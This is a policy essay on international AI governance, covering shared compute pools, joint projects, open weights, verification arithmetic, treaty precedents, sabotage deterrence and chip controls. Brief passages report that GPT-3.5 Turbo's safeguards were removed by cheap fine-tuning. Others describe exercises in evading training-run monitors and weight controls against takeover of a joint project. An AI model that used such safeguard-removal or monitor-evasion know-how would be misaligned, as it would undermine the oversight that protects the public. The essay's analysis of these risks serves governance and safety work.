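Most countries could not contribute much to a frontier project and are asking for something more modest. At the end of the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, Guterres said AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies set up regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the pools would give every country access to a basic level of computing power, but mentions no sum of money or number of chips.

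Many countries lack the computing power to develop AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%, according to figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Only 30 countries host public cloud centres with GPUs. In *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure*, Gill and Dhar compare two engineers working on farm forecasts for West Africa. The one in London can try a new version every half hour, but the one in Lagos may wait days.

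Some governments have already paid for shared chips, though a single company's cluster can be larger than a whole public programme:

| Programme | Money | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Regional pools proposed at Bridgetown | Not stated | Not stated |
| Global Fund for AI, proposed by Guterres | Target of $3 billion | Not stated |
| One of the EU's "AI Factories" | Up to €400 million for computing | About 5,000 |
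| The EU's planned "gigafactories" | €20 billion fund announced in 2025 | About 100,000 each |
| India's subsidised chips | Not stated | 38,000 |
| One company cluster under construction in early 2025 | Not stated | More than 100,000 |

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, but the proposal did not say how much computing power members would share.

At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. An AI Factory with 5,000 chips would need about 19 months. Newer chips would shorten both times by the same proportion. The AI Factory's budget works out at €80,000 per chip, including the equipment that connects the chips. At that price, the UN fund could buy a little over 30,000 chips if it spent nothing on electricity, staff or anything else.

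A regional pool therefore couldn't compete with OpenAI, but it could still be useful. Researchers could use it to adapt an existing model to Kiswahili or test whether a medical translation tool makes dangerous mistakes. Orembo (2026) argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still do harm in a language nobody tested. She reports that Costa Rica's science minister told the UN's Global Dialogue in July that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, the evidence about its risks is too. Shared chips would let more countries produce their own evidence and rely less on what American companies and institutes choose to publish.

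Gill and Dhar point out that a GPU in Hyderabad is of little use to a researcher in Accra without rules on who may use it, when, and what happens to the data. Physicists solved this problem with a computing grid that links 170 centres in 42 countries and gives more than 12,000 scientists access to CERN's data. This took years of work on common software, identity checks and agreements between institutions. A shared pool of AI computing power could use the same identity checks for oversight, by recording who ran each large job and refusing jobs that broke the rules.

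### Who gains when countries trade access for oversight?

Many proposals copy the nuclear bargain, in which countries accept inspections in return for civilian technology. Under Forethought's plan, a country that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted use of the project's models and could trade in AI products. Members would promise not to use AI to violate that country's sovereignty. The plan also sets aside 10% of the project for such countries, which would divide half of it equally and half by population.

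Suppose the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, all 193 UN members qualified for the reserved 10%, and China, Kenya and Barbados bought no shares. The United States would receive its 52% as an investor. Leaving out its small part of the reserved shares, the payments would be roughly:

| Country | What it receives each year | Per person | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $520 billion | $1,500 | Sole control of its frontier AI, and 52% of the capital |
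| China | $9 billion | $6 | Its own frontier models |
| Kenya | $600 million | $11 | Very little at present |
| Barbados | $260 million | $930 | Very little at present |

Barbados does very well because half of the pool is divided without regard to population. For Kenya, cheap use of the models would probably be worth more than the cash. But China would be giving up one of the world's two leading AI industries for less than 1% of the profits. It might accept if it feared a catastrophe, expected to lose the AI race or needed its AI trade with members. Otherwise it would do better to keep its own programme, so the bargain attracts the countries that need the least oversight.

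According to Forethought, the United States would gain from the exchange by sharing the costs, recruiting foreign researchers more easily and securing its supply of chips. The most advanced chip factories need machines made by the Dutch company ASML, so the Netherlands could demand a say in how Americans used the chips in return for supplying the machines. This would give an ally some oversight of the leading country, which few of the other proposals would do.

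Critics say the leading countries have little reason to share, and those countries may not need partners' money. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue, but American companies have raised huge sums without foreign governments. The United States didn't need partners to build satellites either, but it chose to have them, largely to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. That precedent suggests a leader will share with allies when it helps against a rival. A joint AI project of that kind could end racing among its members but make the race with China worse.

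### Would a joint project spread danger or concentrate power?

The more members a joint project has, the more staff and governments a spy could steal from. One reader, commenting on the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, thought it would be hard or impossible to stop the technology spreading, and that this alone might make a joint project undesirable. Hausenloy and colleagues see a related danger in safety research. If a method for getting the same ability from a smaller, safer model leaked, it could make the largest models much more capable. They would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with member countries.

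Countries can avoid much of this risk by sharing the use of a model instead of its weights. With a hosted service, customers send questions and get answers, while the model stays on the operator's computers. The operator can look for misuse and close accounts. It can also cut off an entire country, which may worry governments that saw Anthropic shut down two models worldwide in June 2026 on American orders. A guarantee of access would be more convincing if the customers' governments controlled some of the data centres.

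The other objection is that whoever ran the only advanced AI project could become too powerful for anyone to resist. Forethought prefers a coalition to a project run by the United States alone, because governments that fear each other will demand checks. But it accepts that a single project would concentrate power more than regulated private companies would, and lists this as one of its main hesitations.

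To stop the United States from seizing the project, Forethought would put half of the data centres in other founding countries and give every founder's leadership access to off-switches. It would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. These measures would help before anyone used the model, but a model has to be decrypted to run, at least inside a protected chip, and an off-switch can't delete a copy that officials have already moved elsewhere. If one government could use the switches alone, it could also threaten to shut down the whole project unless the others met its demands.

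Precautions against theft make this problem worse because they leave fewer people with access. Regional pools and joint research don't require a monopoly, so the problem is less severe for them. For a single world project, I would want far better protection against a takeover than anyone has yet designed.

### Should developers publish their models' weights?

Developers already share a great deal without a treaty by publishing model weights that anyone can download. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting these open-weight models may make the world less safe. Few countries can train a model, but many can run a small one on ordinary servers and adapt it to their needs. If rich countries cut off access to open-weight models without offering an alternative, he expects people to turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and foreign providers that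 regulators can't see.

He has some evidence of evasion. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a 2025 survey of cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organisations suspected or knew that staff were using banned AI tools. He also notes that closed models have weaknesses. Researchers removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights were never public, by training it further on ten examples for less than $0.20.

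In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reply, in effect, that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. People can remove the model's safeguards deliberately, and may weaken them by accident when they adapt it. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can repair or withdraw it, but old copies of an open model still work even after its developer publishes a better version.

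Gomes shows that people evade restrictions on chips and chatbots, but does not show that withholding a dangerous model does more harm than releasing it. Withholding a model also gives people time to prepare. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, even five months would let companies repair many of them before criminals could download a comparable open model.

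The two sides disagree less than it seems. Gomes wants chips that can verify what they are running and limit unapproved work, but secure versions are years away, and older chips and home computers would lack these features. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish weights when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Requiring that evidence is the safer rule for the most dangerous models for now. Gomes is still right that countries need an alternative, and cheap hosted access or a regional pool of computing power could provide one.

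### What could rivals safely research together?

Rivals have shared safety ideas before. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, spoke publicly about the coded locks that the United States was fitting to its nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would do something similar. He could explain the purpose of the locks without revealing their design.

The least risky subject for joint AI research is probably verification equipment, such as network taps and sealed computers for checking a data centre's work. It helps each side check the other and does little to improve anyone's models. Methods for testing models and investigating accidents are also fairly safe to share, and AI safety institutes already compare some of their tests. But officials should not share the questions in a biological weapons test or details of unpatched software flaws.

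Sharing research on how models work inside, or on how to make them follow instructions, is riskier because the research can also make models more useful. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI systems do what people wanted, and it helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. The United States and China might still share such work, but they would need to review each result first.

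The United States and China could begin by testing monitoring equipment on a rack of older chips, using a model whose weights are already public. Their engineers would install the equipment together, then take turns trying to run a training job without the other side noticing. Neither country would have to reveal a private model or open a working data centre. Chinese engineers would also gain experience with equipment that their government might later have to trust.

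## What can be done when a country cheats, leaves or never joins?

Inspectors and auditors can only report a breach. Whether a government expects to face consequences depends on how other countries respond and how quickly.

### When is cheating a bad bet?

A government that calculates coolly has a reason to comply when

chance of timely detection × cost of the response > gain from cheating.

Suppose a country would gain 100 from a secret training run, in whatever unit its leaders use, and lose 300 from the other countries' response. The threat of that response deters it if the chance of timely detection is above one in three. If the chance were only 10%, the loss would have to exceed 1,000.

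Detection is timely only if it leaves other countries enough time to confirm the finding, agree on a response and carry it out. Suppose a secret training run lasts four weeks, roughly what 10²⁶ FLOP would take on 100,000 H100 chips, and inspectors have a 20% chance of finding it in any week. They then have a 59% chance of finding it before it ends (1 − 0.8⁴). But if those steps take two weeks, only a discovery in the first two weeks helps.

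| Time needed to respond | Chance of a response before the run ends | Expected cost to the cheat | Does the threat outweigh a gain of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 177 | Yes |
| 1 week | 49% | 146 | Yes |
| 2 weeks | 36% | 108 | Barely |
| 3 weeks | 20% | 60 | No |
| 4 weeks or more | 0% | 0 | No |

In the last row, the cheating country has achieved breakout, so even a penalty ten times as large would make no difference. This assumes that the finished model would put the country beyond punishment, as people who expect the winner to dominate everyone else believe. If the model gave it only a few months' commercial lead, sanctions the following year would still hurt.

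Limits on chips make cheating slower. With 25,000 hidden chips instead of 100,000, the same run would take 16 weeks. Even if the other countries needed four weeks to respond, they would have a 93% chance of acting in time. But if training efficiency tripled over the next year, the run would take just over five weeks and that chance would fall to about 26%, too low to deter cheating.

### What if the accusation is wrong?

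Monitoring equipment makes mistakes. If it wrongly accuses an honest country in 2% of months, the chance of at least one wrongful accusation in two years is

1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 38%.

With ten honest members the figure is 99%. Most accusations may also be wrong if cheating is rare. For example, if a country has a 1% chance of cheating in any month and the equipment catches half of all cheats, about four alarms in five will be false.

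This limits how harsh a penalty can be, because a country decides whether to join as well as whether to comply. Suppose membership is worth 50 to a country and complying takes away 20, so an honest member gains 30 overall. Cheating secretly would gain it 40 more than complying. Over two years, the other members have a 50% chance of punishing a cheat and, because they act on every alarm, a 38% chance of punishing an honest member.

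- Compliance beats cheating only if (0.50 − 0.38) × penalty is more than 40, so the penalty must exceed 333.
- Joining beats staying out only if 0.38 × penalty is less than 30, so the penalty must be below 79.

No penalty meets both conditions. But if a second check clears nine out of ten innocent suspects before they are punished, the chance of wrongful punishment falls to just under 5%, and any penalty between about 88 and 640 meets both. These numbers are invented, but in general a harsher penalty deters honest members as well as cheats, while more accurate detection deters only cheats.

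A fast breakout doesn't leave time for a second check. Countries could agree in advance that a first alarm triggers a mild, reversible response, such as a pause at the suspected cluster, and that the heavy penalty applies only after a breach is confirmed.

Membership is also worth more when the agreement covers more of the world's frontier development. Suppose membership is worth 50 at 60% coverage and its value rises in proportion to coverage. With a penalty of 200 and the second check in place, a country then gains from joining only if coverage exceeds about 35%. An agreement without the United States, which has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance, could cover a quarter at most.

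### Who can order a response?

| Response | Who can order it | How soon it could hurt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Any government, or the inspecting body if its rules allow | Days | Some governments don't care |
| Loss of shared computing power, research or models | Whoever runs them | Days or weeks | Only hurts countries that depend on them |
| Restrictions on trade and chips | Each government, for its own market and exports | Months | Other suppliers may step in |
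| Sanctions binding on every country | The UN Security Council | Months or years | The veto |
| Sabotage or military force | Any government with the means, though rarely lawfully | Hours, after long preparation | Retaliation and war |

Publicity can have practical effects as well as embarrass a country. The financial grey list works because foreign banks react to it without waiting for a vote. Cutting a country off from a shared computing pool is also quick, but the countries most likely to attempt a breakout have plenty of their own chips.

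Only the Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions. It can also authorise force, which international law otherwise allows mainly in self-defence against an armed attack. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and it fails if any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) votes against it. A permanent member must abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but it may vote on sanctions or force. The United States or China could therefore veto Council sanctions or force against itself or a friendly country. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can only recommend sanctions.

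The power to report a breach to the Council would thus help an AI agency enforce the rules against Kenya, but not against either of the two countries that matter most. MIRI's draft treaty tries to avoid this by giving no member of its own council a veto, which makes it harder for the great powers to sign.

### North Korea left and got the bomb

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in under a full safeguards agreement until 1992. The inspectors soon found evidence that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and asked to see two undeclared sites. In March 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. The NPT allows a country to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

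In 1993, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years. In late 2002, the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, saying it had already served the rest of its notice period in 1993.

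The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council that February. China opposed sanctions, and the Council imposed none until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017, and outside analysts estimated in 2025 that it had about 50 warheads.

The inspectors caught North Korea's discrepancy within months, using measurements that the country could not explain. But nobody was willing to respond in time. The United States considered bombing the plutonium site in 1994, but North Korean artillery could already reach Seoul, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. Sanctions later made North Korea poorer without making it give up its weapons. An AI treaty with a right to leave like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty would allow a country to prepare while still a member and then finish the work after leaving.

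### Iran complied and lost the reward

In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and accept extra inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The deal prevented permanent members of the UN Security Council from using their veto to block the return of sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

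The United States left the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA kept reporting that Iran was within its limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year and then exceeded them in steps, reaching 60% enrichment in 2021. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined. Britain, France and Germany then used the 30-day procedure, and the UN sanctions returned that September.

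A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have not seen the main enrichment sites since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). They have lost track of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. On 15 November a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused them access until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected the agency wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked.

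Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. The agency says it cannot rule out that someone has diverted the material. Its head, Rafael Grossi, told the Council in October that he had seen no attempt to repair the damaged plants, so the bombing set back enrichment there. But it also left inspectors unable to monitor the most dangerous material.

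On this record, the decisive mistake came in 2018, when the United States, the strongest party, withdrew the sanctions relief that rewarded Iran for keeping the limits. That gave Iran less reason to keep them. The procedure for restoring UN sanctions without a veto worked as designed, but only after Iran's nuclear sites had been bombed, and it could not bring back the original bargain. For AI, this means the United States and China would each need some assurance that the other could not take the benefits away on a whim.

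### New START lost its inspectors over another quarrel

The New START treaty, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let them inspect each other's bases. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, and when the United States wanted to resume them in August 2022, Russia closed its sites to inspectors. Russia's official reason, according to *FACTBOX* from the state news agency TASS, was that Western sanctions and flight bans after the invasion of Ukraine kept its inspectors from reaching American bases, so only the Americans would have benefited.

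Russia suspended its participation in New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in February 2023 and stopped sending data. The United States then stopped sending most of its own. Yet both said they were keeping to the treaty's limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty's expiry on 5 February 2026. Trump, who wanted a new treaty, declined, and American officials objected to one that left out China. But China will not join an arms control deal until the United States and Russia substantially cut their arsenals, according to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026).

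Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen that November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), a report for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such a pledge doesn't give anyone the right to carry out inspections.

The war in Ukraine stopped New START inspections from resuming, and Washington's interest in China helped end the treaty. A dispute over Taiwan or tariffs could likewise halt inspections under an AI agreement or help end it. New START's limits outlasted its inspections by almost six years, partly because satellites can still count missile silos and submarines. An AI agreement that lost its inspectors would probably collapse sooner, because satellites can't count training runs.

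### The Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive

The most successful case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. Members had to stop buying these chemicals from countries outside the agreement and, later, stop selling to them. An outside country was exempt from the ban if it showed that it met the same standards.

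The Montreal Protocol gave poor countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a fund paid their additional costs. China joined that year and India in 1992, after rich countries had agreed to pay. By 2009 every UN member had joined. Countries have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controls.

Members of the Montreal Protocol usually helped a country in breach before they punished it. When Russia could not meet its deadline in the 1990s for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals, they restricted its exports of the chemicals while donors paid to close the factories that made them. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

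Several things made this easier than it would be with AI. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could profit from selling substitutes. Anyone could measure a violation in the air, and no army expected CFCs to give it an advantage in war. The trade bans didn't cover goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, because members decided that banning them wasn't feasible. A ban on goods designed with uncertified AI would run into the same problem.

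Still, combining a trade ban with a fund fits the arithmetic well. The ban made staying out more expensive, and the fund made joining more attractive, without raising the penalty for an honest mistake. But outsiders have to believe the ban will last. India never joined the NPT, and nuclear exporters tightened their rules after it tested a nuclear device in 1974. In 2008 they exempted India from those rules at the urging of the United States, which wanted closer relations with it.

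### Could countries deter each other by threatening sabotage?

If the Security Council can't act against a great power, a rival might. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect others to sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" that discouraged nuclear war.

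A threatened country would start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, then to missile or bomb attacks on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The rival could back down at each stage. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that such attacks are possible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have weak security, and a determined government could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

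Critics have attacked nearly every step of this argument. A country must first recognise the trigger. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast this with nuclear war, where a missile launch is unmistakable. AI research can become automated gradually, and no single step may seem worth a war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also finds the argument circular. A country would threaten sabotage to make its rival accept inspections, but without inspections it couldn't tell when to carry out the threat.

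AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines would work. One difficulty they described is that a precise threshold, such as a benchmark score, becomes a less reliable measure of the intended danger over time.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for others to notice and disrupt it. They add that a red line needn't be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But both sides would recognise a national blackout, while there may be no single event that marks the move from AI that helps researchers to AI that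 replaces them, which makes vague threats riskier.

The threat of sabotage may also be too small a penalty to deter a country. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a country loses about as much by stopping a project as by having it sabotaged. If sabotage succeeds half the time and a finished project is worth 100, trying is worth 50 on average, minus the money spent, while stopping is worth nothing, so the country tries. MIRI doubts that sabotage would succeed even that often. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, likely affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's essay describes, American and Chinese players routinely sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed down but continued.

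Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is useful in itself. A country that expected attacks would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but it is a weaker claim than saying the threat of sabotage would prevent one.

The hardest question is whether any country would dare to attack a rival's AI project. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a Chinese cyberattack on an American project could invite nuclear retaliation, so Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American dominance. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either power attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. They add that leaders might take the risk if they could see an intelligence explosion under way, as Kennedy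 risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if laboratories became very good at keeping out hackers and saboteurs, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would make a crisis far more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the AI race. Their best argument is that countries will be tempted to attack superintelligence projects whether or not anyone writes a theory about it, so it is better to discuss beforehand what would trigger an attack and use the threat to obtain inspections. But in September 2025 they also compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Since then a second war has followed and inspectors still can't find the uranium, which makes the comparison less favourable to MAIM. China, unlike Iran, could also threaten a nuclear response.

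MIRI would keep deterrence but move the trigger much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can see. Other researchers would make a breakthrough less valuable to the country that achieves it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled attacks, so that it could withstand a rival's breakthrough. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with restraint and mutual reassurance. If a breakthrough no longer promised dominance, countries would gain less from cheating, and a modest penalty might be enough to deter them. Resilience doesn't require anyone to bomb a data centre, but nobody knows whether a country could protect itself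 against a rival's superintelligence.

### How much leverage do chip controls give?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also limits what Chinese companies can rent abroad. Hutong Research estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the share will be a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

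If Chinese firms lost 30% of their computing power and replaced none of it, a project that would have used all of it for ten months would take a little over 14 months. The rule already seems to be having some effect. Tencent said its next generation of models might take longer, and Alibaba said it could scale back its long-term plans for data centres.

Chip controls can slow a country down, but they are poorly suited to stopping a breakout, because chips already in a data centre keep working when deliveries stop. They also give a country no reason to comply if they stay in place whatever it does. The United States introduced them to hold back Chinese AI and did not promise to lift them if China accepted inspections. To use the controls as leverage, it would have to offer to relax them in return for specific steps and be ready to restore them after a breach.

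That offer may be losing its value. In May 2026 China itself banned imports of some Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *China bans import of some Nvidia chips*. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), the economist Haishi Li says the American controls are great news for Chinese chipmakers, which now have the whole home market. These chipmakers still can't meet demand, and Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's products, but Paul Triolo says in the same article that supply could begin to catch up in 2027.

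China is still far from completely replacing American chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes one analyst who says Huawei's chips can handle many of the tasks involved in running existing models. The newspaper has good reason to sound confident, but another analyst it quotes admits that China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. He expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to last for quite some time. As China makes more of its own chips, the remaining leverage will shift from Nvidia to the makers of lithography machines, and so partly from the US government to the Dutch government.

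Besides losing a threat, Washington would find it harder to track chips. It can follow American chips through sales records and location checks, but it has neither for chips that Huawei sells inside China, so inspectors would have to rely more on Chinese factories for their chip register. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls also make verification easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments must take part. If China starts exporting large numbers of AI chips, that advantage will shrink, and a country that the United States has cut off will be able to buy chips from China.

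The Montreal Protocol's trade bans worked because the main producers of CFCs had joined the agreement. If the United States and China both joined an AI agreement, they and their suppliers could refuse chips to almost any country that stayed out. The chip controls the two countries can use against each other are probably as strong now as they will ever be, so an American government that hopes to trade its controls for inspections has a reason to try soon.

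## Would the United States, China and other countries accept this, and who would be in control?

The Trump administration has shown little interest in trading its chip controls for inspections, and it has also avoided binding limits at home. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. Developers can decline, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but Trump delayed signing it after industry objected, PPC Land reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final version, according to Fortune (2026).

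### What the White House accord promises

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models during training and use, especially for help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and for attempts to break into other systems.
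2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

China and Kenya would learn very little from this, though it is a reasonable way to run a company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass different tests set by different auditors, and an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the text allows that its measures may later become law. But Trump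 has ruled out federal regulation of AI, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

Five days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a senior Pentagon official and the head of the government's personnel office. They have 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to assess the risks and existing law. Nothing published by early October gave them a role in enforcing the accord.

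Clayton has already rejected a pause, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He thinks existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with much of the harm, and compares AI to aviation, where the country promoted the industry and safety together. That comparison supports more regulation than he seems to want, because American law has required the government to license pilots and certify aircraft since 1926, and no airline can opt out. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* reports.

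The United States attended the UN's Global Dialogue in July, but sent an adviser who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. It has agreed to exchange warnings with China and lets ICAO audit its aviation regulator. It will evidently accept some outside scrutiny, but letting foreign examiners into its AI companies would go far beyond anything it has offered.

### What does China want?

China's government says it wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and a larger share of the benefits for developing countries. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. He also opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He was presumably thinking of American chip controls, so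 China would probably ask for relief from them in any serious negotiation.

The day before the speech, 29 countries had signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its seat in Shanghai. It aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Nine more countries had joined by November. China was the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and the Russian state outlet Sputnik reports that Russia accepted the agreement on 18 November. The organisation was still preparing for full operation that month. (One Russian report says the agreement took effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree and may have confused the two.)

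According to the Russian business site Klerk.ru, WAICO is meant to help members exchange technology, align their national strategies and run joint research and training, a list that doesn't include inspections. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, in The Business Times, reports that no G7 or EU country had signed by September and argues that the organisation can shape how the world uses AI without having any authority. That seems plausible, because a ministry that trains its staff in Shanghai and builds its services on free Chinese models will probably find Chinese technical standards convenient.

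Tanner and colleagues report a harsher view from a closed meeting of policy specialists in July. Speakers said WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. They also said few African countries had joined, but ten of the first 29 signatories are African, including Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa, according to the list in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, an article on the car and technology website Supercar Blondie.

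WAICO is therefore weak evidence of whether China would accept inspectors. China ratified the agreement quickly, but it wrote the text, hosts the organisation and can probably comply without giving anything up. An offer to let foreigners examine one Chinese data centre would be better evidence of its intentions.

### Seats, capacity and access

Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to put AI near the top of the agenda. The G20 has an advantage over the autumn declarations because the United States, China and India all belong to it. It has also created an oversight body before, the Financial Stability Board, which its leaders set up at the 2009 London summit after the financial crisis. The board's members agreed to review each other's financial rules, but it can't force them to follow its advice. The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could stop Britain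 from getting an AI body with stronger powers.

Most other governments put building capacity ahead of safety. The organisers of the UN Dialogue collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the event. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group that ranked building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A treaty that offered only inspections and compute thresholds would not address the main priority of a government such as Zambia's.

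These governments also want a say in the rules. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," Guterres said in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Dialogue now gives all 193 countries a seat, but that doesn't guarantee them influence, and the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session.

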